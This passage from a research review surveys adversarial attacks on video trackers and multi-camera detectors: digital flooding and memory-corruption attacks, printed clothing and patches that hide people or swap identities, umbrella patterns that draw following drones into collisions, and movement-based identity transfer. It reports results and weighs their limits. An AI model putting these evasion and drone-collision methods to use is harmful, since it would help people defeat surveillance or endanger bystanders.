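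The study uses two attacks. Flooding creates false tracks that take up the tracker's limited places and crowd out real ones. Memory corruption makes each object's vector unlike its previous version, so the tracker can no longer link the two. Each digital attack altered a single frame. Bouzidi and colleagues then tried three simple filters on the altered frames: random colour changes, added noise and slight blurring. The table shows HOTA on MOT17, with the best of the three filters in each case. It also includes Daedalus, an older attack that fills an image with false detections.

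| Tracker | No attack | Daedalus | Flooding | Flooding, filtered | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 53.2 | 46.8 | 53.4 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 42.4 | 41.4 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 57.1 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 54.4 | 45.5 | 56.2 | 48.0 | 51.0 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 53.4 | 41.7 | 53.5 |

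The largest loss came on MOT20, where memory corruption cut MeMOTR's HOTA from 69.6 to 37.7. In one MOT17 video, flooding in frame 10 made MeMOTR drop every track in frame 11. The tracker started no new ones until frame 25, although the frames in between were unaltered.

Bouzidi and colleagues argue that attacks designed for older trackers don't work well on these models. This is true of hijacking on most of them; on MOT20, for example, it lowered MOTRv2's HOTA only from 59.6 to 58.3. Their claim is less true of Daedalus, which came within three points of flooding on four of the five trackers in the table. The new attacks are clearly stronger mainly against Samba and, on MOT20, MeMOTR, which both have more elaborate memories.

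MOTR's results provide little evidence about either mechanism. Every attack in the main comparison lowered its HOTA to about 46, including hijacking, which is designed to mislead a Kalman filter that MOTR doesn't have. A generic attack that wasn't aimed at the memory lowered it to 49.9. MOTR seems fragile under almost any calculated change to the pixels.

Filtering restored about 85% of what MeMOTR lost to flooding and 60% of what it lost to memory corruption. For Samba under memory corruption the share was 20%, and for MOTR about 4%. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that false tracks depend on fine noise, which filters disrupt, while memory corruption changes the vectors of real objects in a way that survives filtering. They compared the filtered results with unfiltered clean video, so the filters themselves may account for part of the remaining gap. On the other hand, they didn't recalculate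 the attacks to get around the filters, as a determined attacker might. (Defences that check whether a tracker's output is consistent are in "Tests of defences that look for inconsistency".)

### From altered pixels to real scenes

Digital attacks require control over the video's pixels, which someone walking past a camera doesn't have. An attacker who can intercept the feed has that control, but could also replay old footage or cut the connection. Attacking the tracker instead has little advantage except that it is harder to notice.

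Calculating the changes also takes too long for live video. Bouzidi and colleagues needed about three seconds per frame on a consumer graphics card, and about one second on a data-centre processor. A camera running at 30 frames per second records a new frame every 0.03 seconds, so the calculation is 30 to 90 times too slow. They propose preparing the changes in advance on a different model, but this is much less effective. With three altered frames, flooding calculated on MeMOTR itself reduced MeMOTR's HOTA from 67.4 to 29.1, while the same attack calculated on MOTRv2 reduced it only to 60.1.

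The main defence of digital tests is that they reveal weaknesses an attacker may be able to exploit physically. Jia and colleagues expected their method to work with printed patches, but left that for later research. Bouzidi and colleagues simulated two kinds of interference with the camera: sound that shakes the image stabiliser and blurs the picture, and electromagnetic pulses that add coloured stripes. They kept both within limits taken from earlier measurements on real cameras, but didn't test the attack on real hardware. When they tuned the interference to corrupt the trackers' memory, HOTA on MOT17 fell by 6 to 16 points. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* notes that an earlier attack using a projector worked in the physical world but needed dark surroundings.

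Some of these weaknesses are much easier to trigger than others. Hijacking relies on a wrong velocity estimate, which a pedestrian can cause by stopping behind a van. TraSw relies on confusion between overlapping people, which also happens by accident in ordinary crowds. F&F needs several false boxes around a person for a few frames, so a physical version would need a pattern that both creates and prevents detections. BankTweak needs different, precisely calculated changes to two people's appearance over five consecutive frames. A fixed pattern on clothing can't provide that, so BankTweak is probably the least relevant attack for someone who can only walk past the camera.

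## Physical patterns and movement in front of a single camera

An attacker can recalculate the pixels of a digital attack for every frame, but a printed pattern stays the same while the distance, angle and light change. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether any printed pattern could keep working under those conditions.

### The 2017 dispute over moving viewpoints

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a moving camera defeats such patterns. They expected an altered stop sign to fool a car's detector only over a narrow range of distances, so the detector would still recognise the sign in most frames as the car approached. A rolling majority vote over recent frames would then identify the sign correctly.

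In one experiment, researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, their most effective pattern against the YOLO detector cut detection from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, the detector found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the ordinary ones. The researchers also drove towards larger printed signs, still smaller than real ones, while a camera recorded two frames per second. In one run, the detector mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest.

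The evidence was weaker than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector missed 72% of the ordinary signs, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. Distance also didn't always help the detector. At 1.5 metres it detected only 7% of signs with one coarser pattern, calculated for a different network, compared with 30% of ordinary signs.

OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) replied about a week later. It acknowledged that standard altered images are fragile, since magnifying one by 0.2% was enough to stop it from fooling a classifier. But it also presented images that kept working across many scales and perspectives.

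Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method, expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack looks for an altered image x′ that maximises log P(y | x′), where P is the probability that the network assigns to a chosen wrong label y. Expectation over transformation instead maximises an average:

E[log P(y | t(x′))], with t drawn at random from T

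Each t is one way the image might change before it reaches the network, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or a view from further away. T is the range of these changes. A second term keeps the altered object looking like the original. A wider range T generally requires a more visible alteration.

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 flat images and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the network classified the images under the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The network classified it as a rifle in 82 photos, as something else wrong in 16 and as a turtle in two. A printed baseball received the chosen wrong label in 59 photos, another wrong label in 31 and the correct label in 10.

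These tests used a classifier, which labels a whole image without having to find the object first. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) raised this objection next in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two detectors on another team's images and videos of altered stop signs that had fooled a classifier. Both detectors found the signs about as well as real ones. The other team had cropped each frame to the sign and shrunk it to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector draws its own box around an object, never quite accurately, so a pattern also has to work when it is off-centre. Lu, Sibai and colleagues wrote in October 2017 that there was no evidence that such a pattern existed.

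*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, December 2017) reported patterns that fooled two detectors, including patterns on physical objects, although the alterations had to be large. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), a poster covering a stop sign fooled YOLO in 72.5% of video frames outdoors, and stickers did so in 63.5%. The poster attack also transferred to a second detector, Faster R-CNN, fooling it in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors.

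A majority vote does badly against rates like these. If the detector finds the sign in 27.5% of frames, independently, a majority vote over nine frames recognises it about 7% of the time, while a system that needs only one detection in the nine recognises it 94% of the time. The moving viewpoint therefore still helped in 2018, but only if the system required few detections and the frames were independent.

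### Why the misses come in runs

An ordinary pattern tends to fail when the view changes, so frames taken from different distances are partly independent tests of it. Expectation over transformation reduces that independence by selecting patterns that work across the whole range of views the camera will pass through. Success then depends more on whatever stays the same throughout an encounter, and a pattern that works in one frame tends to work in nearly all of them.

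Athalye and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the effect. They made 200 altered textures for simulated 3D objects and tested each in 100 random views. The success rate averaged 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, because some textures worked far better than others. The correlation between two random views of the same object is therefore about

ρ = 0.217² / (0.834 × 0.166) ≈ 0.34.

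Ten views of one object carry about as much information as 2.5 independent ones, according to the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of views and ρ is the correlation between them. For the flat images, which varied much less, ρ is about 0.06, and ten views are equivalent to between six and seven independent ones. These views were random, so successive video frames should be even more correlated.

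### Patterned clothing against four trackers

Huang, Ren and colleagues (July 2026) designed the clothing pattern in *AdvSerial* to cause long runs of missed detections. They optimised it on short rendered sequences as well as single images, and penalised a detection more heavily when it ended a long run of misses. This makes it a harder test for trackers than patterns developed on single images.

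They put the pattern on rendered pedestrians and ran four trackers on the video. The table also includes AdvReal, an earlier pattern from the same group.

| Tracker | Failure rate, ordinary clothing | Failure rate, AdvReal | Failure rate, AdvSerial | Longest loss, ordinary clothing | Longest loss, AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SORT | 7.7% | 28.6% | 56.7% | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | 8.5% | 61.5% | 89.5% | 8 frames | 47 frames |
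| QDTrack | 14.6% | 36.9% | 29.2% | 13 frames | 13 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.6% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 6 frames | 8 frames |

The clothing mainly disrupted trackers that depend on a detector. Deep SORT and ByteTrack only link boxes that a separate detector supplies, so they have nothing to link when the detector stops producing boxes. ByteTrack uses a second round of matching to recover weak detections, but this didn't prevent the failure. Huang and colleagues think the pattern pushed the detector's confidence below even the lower threshold used in that round. The clothing hardly affected SiamRPN++, a single-object tracker that works without a detector.

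QDTrack's results are harder to interpret. It also detects objects, but it learns to compare many regions of each frame by appearance, and Huang and colleagues say this compensates for some of the missed detections. The pattern may also have worked less well against the detector QDTrack used. The study's figures leave it unclear how much the choice of detector matters. Patterns trained on YOLO detectors fooled Faster R-CNN in 4 to 30% of cases in one comparison, but a YOLO-trained pattern did so in more than 76% in another.

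SiamRPN++ is limited as a defence because it needs an initial bounding box around the person. It can keep following someone who puts on a patterned coat during tracking, but it can't find someone who is already wearing one when they enter the view.

The failure rate is hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues neither define it nor say how many sequences they used. Eight of the twelve values in the table are rounded multiples of 1/130, so the rate may be the share of frames in 130-frame clips in which the tracker lost the person, rather than the share of tracks that failed.

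The longest losses matter more for a tracker's memory, because gaps of 74 and 47 frames would outlast the 30 frames for which Deep SORT and similar trackers usually keep a lost track. But when Huang and colleagues ran YOLOv2 alone on a simulated junction, the longest run of misses was typically about 11 frames and never more than about 29, so a 30-frame memory would bridge every gap. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the trackers used a different detector or were slow to resume after a gap.

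All of this comes from rendered video. Huang and colleagues also printed the clothing and filmed it, but they measured only detection in single frames. In one set of 525 filmed images, the detector YOLOv5n missed the wearer in 392, or 75%. In ten videos, it found people in ordinary clothing every time, but it found people in the patterned clothing in 9% of frames when they stood still and 36% when they walked. The difference is probably due to moving limbs, which cover parts of the pattern and expose the body's outline.

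Walking is the case that matters most for surveillance. If the detector misses a walking person in 64% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of 30 misses in a row is about 1 in 550,000, so an existing track would almost certainly survive. Someone already wearing the pattern when they enter the camera's view has a better chance of evading tracking. At 25 frames per second, a tracker that needs six consecutive detections to start a track would take about 30 seconds on average, while one that needs three would take 1.3 seconds. Real misses surely cluster, which would change these numbers a great deal, but frame-level averages from ten videos don't show by how much.

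Some of the filmed results also contradict the rendered ones. In simulation, the pattern worked at least 95% of the time from behind, but with a real camera, its success against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 dropped almost to zero from some rear angles. A person who evades detection from the front may therefore be detected after turning around.

Most of the detectors in the filmed tests date from 2016 to 2020. Against newer ones Huang and colleagues used rendered images and a pattern trained on YOLOv2. YOLOv8n, from 2023, found 64% of the wearers, and YOLOv12n, from 2025, found 92%. That is encouraging for anyone with an up-to-date system, but it doesn't show how YOLOv12n would cope with a pattern trained on YOLOv12n. (The study's test on a multi-camera detector is in "Experiments that attack several views at once".)

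### A printed patch that creates a second box

A printed pattern can also mislead a tracker without hiding the wearer. The patch in *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the detector report an extra person in a box that overlaps the wearer's own. The tracker may then give the wearer's identity number to the false box. Hijacking and F&F do something similar digitally, but they need a new calculation for each frame, while *PapMOT* uses one fixed pattern.

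The overlap was essential. In digital tests on ByteTrack, the researchers' measure of identity switches fell from 79.5 with the full method to 7.2 when they dropped the part of the training that fits the false box to the real one. A patch that only creates false detections clutters the output but leaves most identities unchanged.

For the physical tests, Long and colleagues trained patches on one tracker, FairMOT, printed them on 50-centimetre boards and tried them on ByteTrack. They show three scenes:

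- A person carrying a patch received a new identity number within 30 frames.
- A person carrying a patch walked in front of somebody else. The tracker gave the carrier two identities at once, and a switch occurred as they passed.
- A patch stood still and the tracker took it for a person. Someone who walked behind it came out with a different number.

Plain white boards, plain black boards and a board with an ordinary photograph caused no identity switches, so covering part of the body doesn't explain the effect. But the physical tests are demonstrations without a success rate or a count of failed attempts, so they show that a printed patch can cause a switch but not how often it does.

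The three patches also worked only between 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera, and generally only within about 15 degrees of facing it. Many surveillance cameras hang too high or too far away for that. But an identity attack doesn't need long, because the wrong number can remain after the patch has stopped working, whereas a hiding pattern has to work for as long as the person is in view. A person walking straight towards a camera at 1.4 metres per second takes about two seconds to cross the working range of the best patch, which is ample time for a switch within 30 frames.

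### Drones that follow one person

SiamRPN++ resisted AdvSerial well because it doesn't use a detector. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study for the NDSS 2026 security conference, attacked this type of tracker in drones that follow a chosen person at a set distance. Its pattern, printed on an umbrella, shrinks the box that the tracker draws around its target, while the tracker's confidence that it still has the target stays high.

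Box size matters because many such drones use it to judge distance. An object of real size s at distance d appears in the image with size

p = f × s / d,

where f is the camera's focal length. If the box gets smaller, the drone's control software concludes that the person is moving away and flies closer until the box regains its original size. Suppose a drone starts 12 metres from a person 1.7 metres tall, and the tracker's box shrinks to a region 40 centimetres high. The drone stops at 12 × 0.4 / 1.7, or about 2.8 metres. The extra frames give the system no chance to correct itself here, since each error brings the camera nearer to the pattern.

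Xie and colleagues first tested four trackers whose internals they knew. For safety, someone carried the drone by hand instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and moving forward until the box was back to its original size. The final distance was 6 metres or less in every trial but one, though trials that started at 6 metres met that criterion before the drone moved. Half a metre is a more telling threshold because a drone that close could collide. Patterns optimised without simulating the drone's approach never brought it within half a metre, but two patterns optimised for the whole approach did so every time.

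The tests used the same person and place as the training videos. On recorded video, Xie and colleagues measured the share of frames that met their conditions for success, averaged over a range of thresholds. The result was 53.6% for people and places seen in training and 34.0% when both were new. Results from a scene chosen in advance therefore overstate how well the pattern would work elsewhere.

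They then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing how the tracking software worked:

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | within 9 metres in 6 flights, within 6 metres in 3, no collisions |
| DJI Neo | about 2 metres | collision in 6 flights |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 metres | collision in 8 flights |

Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones. The failure of the others suggests that the umbrella alone didn't cause the successes, and that success against a known model doesn't reliably predict success against an unknown one. The pattern that worked looks a little like a standing person, which may help explain the trackers' mistake.

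Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack a check on the state of the tracking that the Mini 4 Pro has. If so, the safeguard that prevented collisions was in the control software and not in the tracker. (How the pattern fares against consistency checks is in "Tests of defences that look for inconsistency".)

### Movement without a pattern

An evader may not need a pattern. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, from December 2025, tests whether people can pass their identity number to someone else just by how they move. The tracker can go wrong even when the detector reports every box correctly.

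The weakness is the motion model's assumption of constant velocity. Call two people A and B, their tracks a and b, and the mismatch between a person's box and a track's prediction c. Since the tracker chooses the pairing with the lowest total mismatch, it swaps the two identities whenever

c(A, b) + c(B, a) < c(A, a) + c(B, b).

This practically never happens when people are far apart. When they are close together and one of them departs from the predicted motion, the matching algorithm can work as intended and still choose the wrong pairing, because the bad prediction gives that pairing the lower total.

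In the simulated trials, software with full knowledge of SORT steered one pedestrian in real time. It did this in 100 randomised runs in each of three settings: a high surveillance camera, people crossing in front of a stopped car, and people walking alongside a moving one. The researchers then ran five other trackers on the same movements. In the filmed trials, volunteers from the research team followed general rules about 40 times per setting, without seeing the tracker's output. The table gives the range of success rates across the three settings.

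| Tracker | Uses appearance | Simulation | Filmed, similar clothes | Filmed, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | no | 100% | 30–37.5% | 25–37.5% |
| ByteTrack | no | 45–89% | 20–40% | 20–32.5% |
| OC-SORT | no | 69–92% | 27.5–40% | 30–40% |
| Deep OC-SORT | yes | 74–93% | 30–45% | 20–32.5% |
| BoT-SORT | yes | 74–79% | 6.5–37.5% | 0–17.5% |
| StrongSORT | yes | 77–85% | 0–15% | 0% |

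Some of these errors would have happened anyway. When two people crossed paths at random, trackers mixed up their identities in up to 16% of simulated cases and 20% of filmed ones. When people walked beside the car, deliberate movement roughly doubled Deep OC-SORT's error rate, from 20% for ordinary crossings to 45%. From the surveillance camera, the rate rose from 14% to 45%. With 40 trials, the plausible range for a 45% rate is about 30 to 60%.

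The gap between simulation and film is probably wider than the table shows, because the filmed trials had a looser definition of success. A simulated trial succeeded only if the two identities swapped and stayed swapped, while a filmed trial succeeded if either person's number passed to the other. Real people can't move as precisely as simulated ones, and the simulator supplied perfect bounding boxes, whereas a real detector is less reliable when one person covers another.

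The settings also favoured the attack. In the filmed surveillance trials, the other person walked straight ahead at a steady 1.1 metres per second, whereas a stranger might slow down or step aside. The driving trials took place in a large empty car park. It isn't clear how a crowd would change the result, because there would be more people to be confused with but less room to move.

Appearance features helped only when the two people looked different. In simulation, where both wore the same outfit, the three trackers that use appearance did no better overall than the ones that don't. On film, different clothing cut BoT-SORT's errors to between 0 and 17.5% and StrongSORT's to zero. StrongSORT resisted most attempts even when the clothes were similar. The researchers attribute this partly to its modified Kalman filter, which adjusts the weight it gives new detections, and partly to how it smooths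 over short gaps.

More flexible motion models might help other trackers too. Depth measurements from a second camera or a lidar might also help, because they would separate two people whose boxes overlap in the image. However, engineers set the motion model to fit the way most people walk, and a tracker tuned to allow unusual movement may make more identity switches when nobody is attacking it.

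## Experiments that attack several views at once

A second camera sees a pattern from another direction at the same moment. If the pattern works from only one of the two directions, a system that accepts a detection from either camera will still detect the wearer. Whether a pattern can work from both directions depends on how far apart the cameras are, the pattern's design, and how the system combines the views. In some networks, an error in one view can spread to the others.

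### Moving a patch from one view to another

Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues (2021) were the first to test this, in *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting*. They placed a hiding patch designed for one view onto people in that reference view, then used a perspective transformation to work out how it would look from the other cameras. The WildTrack footage provided real, simultaneous views, but the patch was added digitally. A separate YOLOv2 detector processed each view.

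Because people wore the patch on both front and back, the researchers used two reference cameras facing each other. The table shows the detector's recall.

| Camera | Reference camera | Recall without patch | Recall with patch | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | itself | 17.4% | 1.0% | 94% |
| 7 | 1 | 44.2% | 7.0% | 84% |
| 4 | 1 | 30.3% | 15.9% | 48% |
| 6 | 1 | 7.6% | 4.0% | 47% |
| 5 | itself | 43.4% | 9.7% | 78% |
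| 3 | 5 | 24.6% | 10.3% | 58% |
| 2 | 5 | 23.0% | 20.9% | 9% |

The patch kept most of its effect at camera 7 and lost nearly all of it at camera 2. These figures combine the effects of angle, distance and crowding, and the detector missed most people even without a patch. Tarchoun and colleagues therefore photographed 18 people one at a time, from seven angles and two distances. The detector found the person in all 252 photos before the researchers added a patch. They tried one patch trained only on the 90-degree view and another on both the 90- and 60-degree views.

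| Angle | Missed, patch trained on 90° | Missed, patch trained on 90° and 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 29% | 35% |
| 30° | 25% | 28% |
| 60° | 8% | 0% |
| 90° | 61% | 72% |
| 120° | 7% | 4% |
| 150° | 7% | 18% |
| 175° | 17% | 17% |

Moving the camera by 30 degrees cut the first patch's success from 61% to 7 or 8%. With one camera at 90 degrees and another at 60, the chance of evading both can't exceed 8%, the lower of the two rates, however strongly the results are correlated. Tarchoun and colleagues likewise write that a patch facing several views is only as strong as it is in its weakest view.

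Adding the 60-degree view to the training didn't help at that angle, where the detector found everybody. But this was a single attempt with at most 36 photos per angle, so some of the smaller differences are probably chance. The patches also worked better at 5 degrees than at 60, which is odd. If 90 degrees is head-on, a flat patch seen from 5 degrees appears less than a tenth of its full width, so little of the pattern should be visible. The digital projection may be unreliable at such steep angles.

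### Three cameras in front of a screen

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues, 2023) trained patches on several views at once and tested them with real cameras. Three webcams were placed in a row, 70 centimetres apart, to imitate the front cameras of a car. A computer screen facing the middle camera showed the patches at distances of 100, 150 and 200 centimetres, although one caption in the paper gives 50 to 150. Each webcam fed its own copy of the YOLOv3 detector, and the results were not combined.

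These were appearing attacks, in which each patch was meant to make the detectors report a person, car, traffic light or stop sign that wasn't there. A camera counted as fooled if its detector reported the intended object with a score above 50%.

Both methods are forms of expectation over transformation. The older one, ShapeShifter, trains a patch under two-dimensional changes such as resizing, rotation and shearing. The new one, Transcender-MC, places the patch on a simulated 3D object and renders it from left, central and right cameras at every training step. Răduţoiu and colleagues made 128 patches per target object with ShapeShifter and 224 with Transcender-MC, and showed each patch at all three distances, for totals of 1,536 and 2,688 trials.

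| Result | ShapeShifter | Transcender-MC |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled at least one camera | 51% | 71% |
| Fooled all three cameras | 22% | 33% |
| Fooled all three, as a share of those that fooled at least one | 43% | 46% |

The paper describes the new method as 11% more effective because the share of patches that fooled all three cameras rose by 11 percentage points, from 22% to 33%. That is a relative increase of 50%. But patches that fooled one camera also fooled the other two about as often with either method, as the last row of the table shows. Training on several views therefore seems mainly to have produced more patches that worked at all.

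The three cameras' results were far from independent. If they had been independent and the cameras equally easy to fool, a 71% chance of fooling at least one would mean a 34% chance of fooling each and a 4% chance of fooling all three. Part of the dependence comes from combining results for patches that work well with results for patches that don't. ShapeShifter's "person" patches fooled all three cameras in 48% of trials and its "car" patches in 37%, while its traffic light and stop sign patches almost never did. For "person", the older method did better than the new one.

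A system that accepts an object when any one camera detects it would have accepted a false object in 71% of the Transcender-MC trials, compared with 33% for a system that requires all three cameras to agree. The 71% does not measure how often a person could hide from the first system, because that person would have to evade all three cameras.

The camera positions also limit what the study shows. All three cameras faced the front of the screen, and the outer two viewed it from about 35 degrees off-centre at one metre and 19 degrees at two metres. Cameras on opposite sides of a public square have much more different views, and no flat patch can face both. Views from a car on the road would be even more alike than those in the laboratory, because at 20 metres, moving a camera 70 centimetres to one side changes the viewing angle by only 2 degrees.

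Răduţoiu and colleagues also rendered the patches on three simulated objects rotated by small random angles, then displayed those images on the screen. The table shows how often a patch fooled all three cameras, averaged over the four target objects.

| Surface | ShapeShifter | Transcender-MC |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on the screen | 22% | 33% |
| Road sign | 8.1% | 16.5% |
| Billboard | 2.5% | 9.3% |
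| T-shirt | 1.9% | 4.6% |

The billboard is flat and doesn't distort the patch, so turning it was apparently enough to remove most of the effect. ShapeShifter's "person" patches fell from 48% to 3% on the billboard. Transcender-MC had trained on signs and billboards but not on T-shirts, which may be why it did so poorly on them.

### How shared features can spread an error

Under decision fusion, altering one camera's view can't change the output of the other cameras' detectors. Feature fusion combines the views before detection, so one altered view can affect the detections made from all of them.

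MVDeTr, a successor to the MVDet detector, is a good example. Once the features from all seven WildTrack views are on the ground map, a network component combines them. For each location p, it reads the features x at a small number of other points and adds them up:

y(p) = a₁ × x(p + Δ₁) + a₂ × x(p + Δ₂) + … + a_R × x(p + Δ_R)

Each Δ points to a location where the network reads features, and each a is the weight given to those features. The network calculates both from the features at p, and the locations can be in any of the views. A clear view from one camera can therefore fill a gap in another, but misleading features in one view can also enter the calculation for all the others.

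In a simplified example, four cameras each contribute +2 in favour of a pedestrian at some spot, and the system reports her if the total is above zero. If an attack changes one camera's contribution to −10, the total becomes 3 × 2 − 10 = −4, and the system no longer reports her. With decision fusion, the other three cameras would still report her.

Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, attacked the pointers directly. In one version, a single patch in each view attracted the pointers and misled the detector. In the other, one patch redirected the pointers to a second patch that misled the detector. Attacks designed for ordinary transformers had failed against deformable transformers. In *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, the conference version of the study, Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues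 (2025) attributed this failure mainly to the pointers changing with each image.

Patches covering 0.1% of the total area of the seven views reduced MVDeTr's MODA to 0%. MODA subtracts false detections as well as missed people, so a score of zero doesn't mean the system found nobody. With 20 people present, a system that finds 12 of them and reports 12 others who don't exist also scores zero. The study's example images show both missed people and false detections. A sudden burst of false detections may be a poor result for someone trying to pass unnoticed.

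The attacks also succeeded when Alam and colleagues altered only some of the camera views. In the one-patch version, each patch was 46 by 46 pixels, and roughly three of these make up 0.1% of the total area, so altering three of the seven views may have been enough. In another test, they put the patches that redirect pointers in different views from those that carry the misleading content. The attack still worked, so misleading content in one view could affect the result through pointers changed in another.

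With decision fusion, altering three cameras would leave the other four detectors working normally, and at least one of those four would cover any spot that four cameras can see. But separate detectors may find far fewer people even without an attack. YOLOv2 found between 8% and 44% of the people in Tarchoun and colleagues' unaltered WildTrack views, while systems that fuse features reach a MODA above 90. Giving up feature fusion to contain this attack could therefore lose more detections than it saves, at least in a crowd.

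A patch designed without accounting for the fusion step does much worse. Răduţoiu and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Tarchoun and two co-authors in which a patch designed for single-view detectors performed poorly against a multi-view one, and had less effect when it appeared in fewer views. Exploiting the weakness in MVDeTr therefore seems to require an attack aimed at that type of network. Alam and colleagues also had full access to the model and to the loss function used in its training.

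Their attack was also entirely digital. They tested it on 40 frames and didn't limit the colours inside a patch. Nothing in the method makes the patches in different views look like one object seen from different sides, and a person walking among seven cameras can't show each of them a separately calculated image. Alam and colleagues suggest printing the single patch on a T-shirt and using a bag or tent for the second one, but they didn't try either.

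### Detectors that combine cameras with memory

Research on cars mostly uses nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from six cameras that together cover 360 degrees around the car. Neighbouring views overlap only near their edges, so a given pedestrian usually appears in only one. A multi-camera detector on such a car therefore gets most of its additional images of a pedestrian from earlier frames.

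Huang and colleagues tested their clothing pattern, AdvSerial, on Sparse4D-v3, a detector that combines images from several cameras and points in time. They compared eight patterns on a small sample of nuScenes. A successful attack lowers average precision, which summarises a detector's accuracy over all confidence thresholds.

| Pattern | Missed | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 60.0 |
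| T-SEA | 36.2% | 57.6 |
| AdvReal | 36.2% | 57.6 |
| AdvPatch | 40.5% | 60.7 |
| TRD-Patch | 41.4% | 61.0 |
| AdvTexture | 42.6% | 56.8 |
| NatPatch | 57.8% | 53.3 |
| AdvTshirt | 64.6% | 54.5 |
| AdvSerial | 65.8% | 51.9 |

The detector missed 36% of pedestrians even without an attack. Assuming it also missed those people during the attack, AdvSerial hid 47% of the rest.

Huang and colleagues attribute the results to consistency. They argue that T-SEA and AdvReal failed because they disturb individual frames unevenly and the detector's memory filters the disturbances out, while AdvSerial succeeded because it suppresses detection of the person in every frame. AdvTshirt doesn't fit this explanation well. It is an older pattern for the front of a shirt, and Huang and colleagues list it among designs whose simplified flat transformations often fail in realistic conditions, yet it came within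 about a point of AdvSerial. NatPatch, designed to look natural, also did well, while AdvReal had no measurable effect on misses even though its designers had simulated lighting and wrinkled cloth. Training on sequences may help, but it isn't necessary, and the table doesn't show what the three successful patterns have in common.

With AdvSerial, misses nearly doubled but average precision fell by only 8 points. Many of the missing detections were probably still there with scores below the cut-off, so a lower threshold or a tracker that uses weak detections might recover them.

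*SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests memory more closely by comparing two versions of the same detector. It notes that in earlier studies, shared overhead maps and multiple frames generally made detectors more robust to flat patches. For their own attack, the researchers inserted a solid two-metre cylinder into nuScenes recordings, 10 centimetres from the rear corner of each target car, and rendered it with the correct perspective in all six cameras. The cylinder stayed in the same place from frame to frame and was hidden by anything in front of it.

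The researchers designed a separate cylinder for each detector. They compared the results with those for a plain grey cylinder, so that cars missed only because a cylinder blocked them from view didn't count as successful attacks. A car counted as detected if the reported 3D box overlapped the labelled one by at least half.

| Detector | Uses earlier frames | Car detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | no | 51.5% |
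| BEVDet4D | yes | 50.1% |
| BEVFormer | yes | 32.2% |

BEVDet4D adds earlier frames to BEVDet and uses the same type of image network at the same resolution. The extra frames reduced the loss by little more than a point, presumably because the cylinder had been just as misleading in those frames. BEVFormer was more resistant, but it also has a larger image network and uses sharper images, so its advantage can't be attributed to its use of earlier frames.

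Li and colleagues also built a real cylinder and stood it next to a car. In one example the detector's box for the car shifted, and in another the detector reported a second car that wasn't there. Li and colleagues give no success rate for this demonstration.

*AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether memory would help more if the earlier views had been good, using a traffic cone inserted into nuScenes recordings. The attack altered the cone's colours to hide it from BEVFormer, a detector that carries its overhead map forward from frame to frame. An attack succeeded if a cone that the detector could normally find scored below 0.3.

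The attack succeeded 85.6% of the time when the cone had the altered colours in every frame, and 71.3% of the time when it had them only in the current frame. Normal earlier frames therefore prevented the attack from succeeding in about one case in seven. A conventional tracker with R = 60 would have kept its track through a single missed frame. BEVFormer apparently relies much more on the current image than on earlier ones.

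The altered cone worked best near the distance used in its training. In a separate test, its average detection score was 0.07 at 6.5 metres, 0.28 at 8 metres and 0.60 at 10 metres. An approaching car would probably detect the cone at 10 metres and might stop detecting it as it got closer.

Cui and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, so their six-camera experiment tests an attack on just one view. They also attacked two detectors that combine cameras with a lidar. Changing the cone's colours without altering the lidar data hid the cone from DeepInteraction every time, but from BEVFusion in only 23% of cases. A second type of sensor can evidently add a lot of protection or almost none, depending on how the network uses it.

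### A full-size car and six real cameras

Most of these experiments added their patterns to recorded video. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, instead covered a full-size Audi with a printed pattern and recorded it with six cameras arranged as in nuScenes. Only this experiment and the webcam study measured a success rate with a physical pattern and several real cameras running at once.

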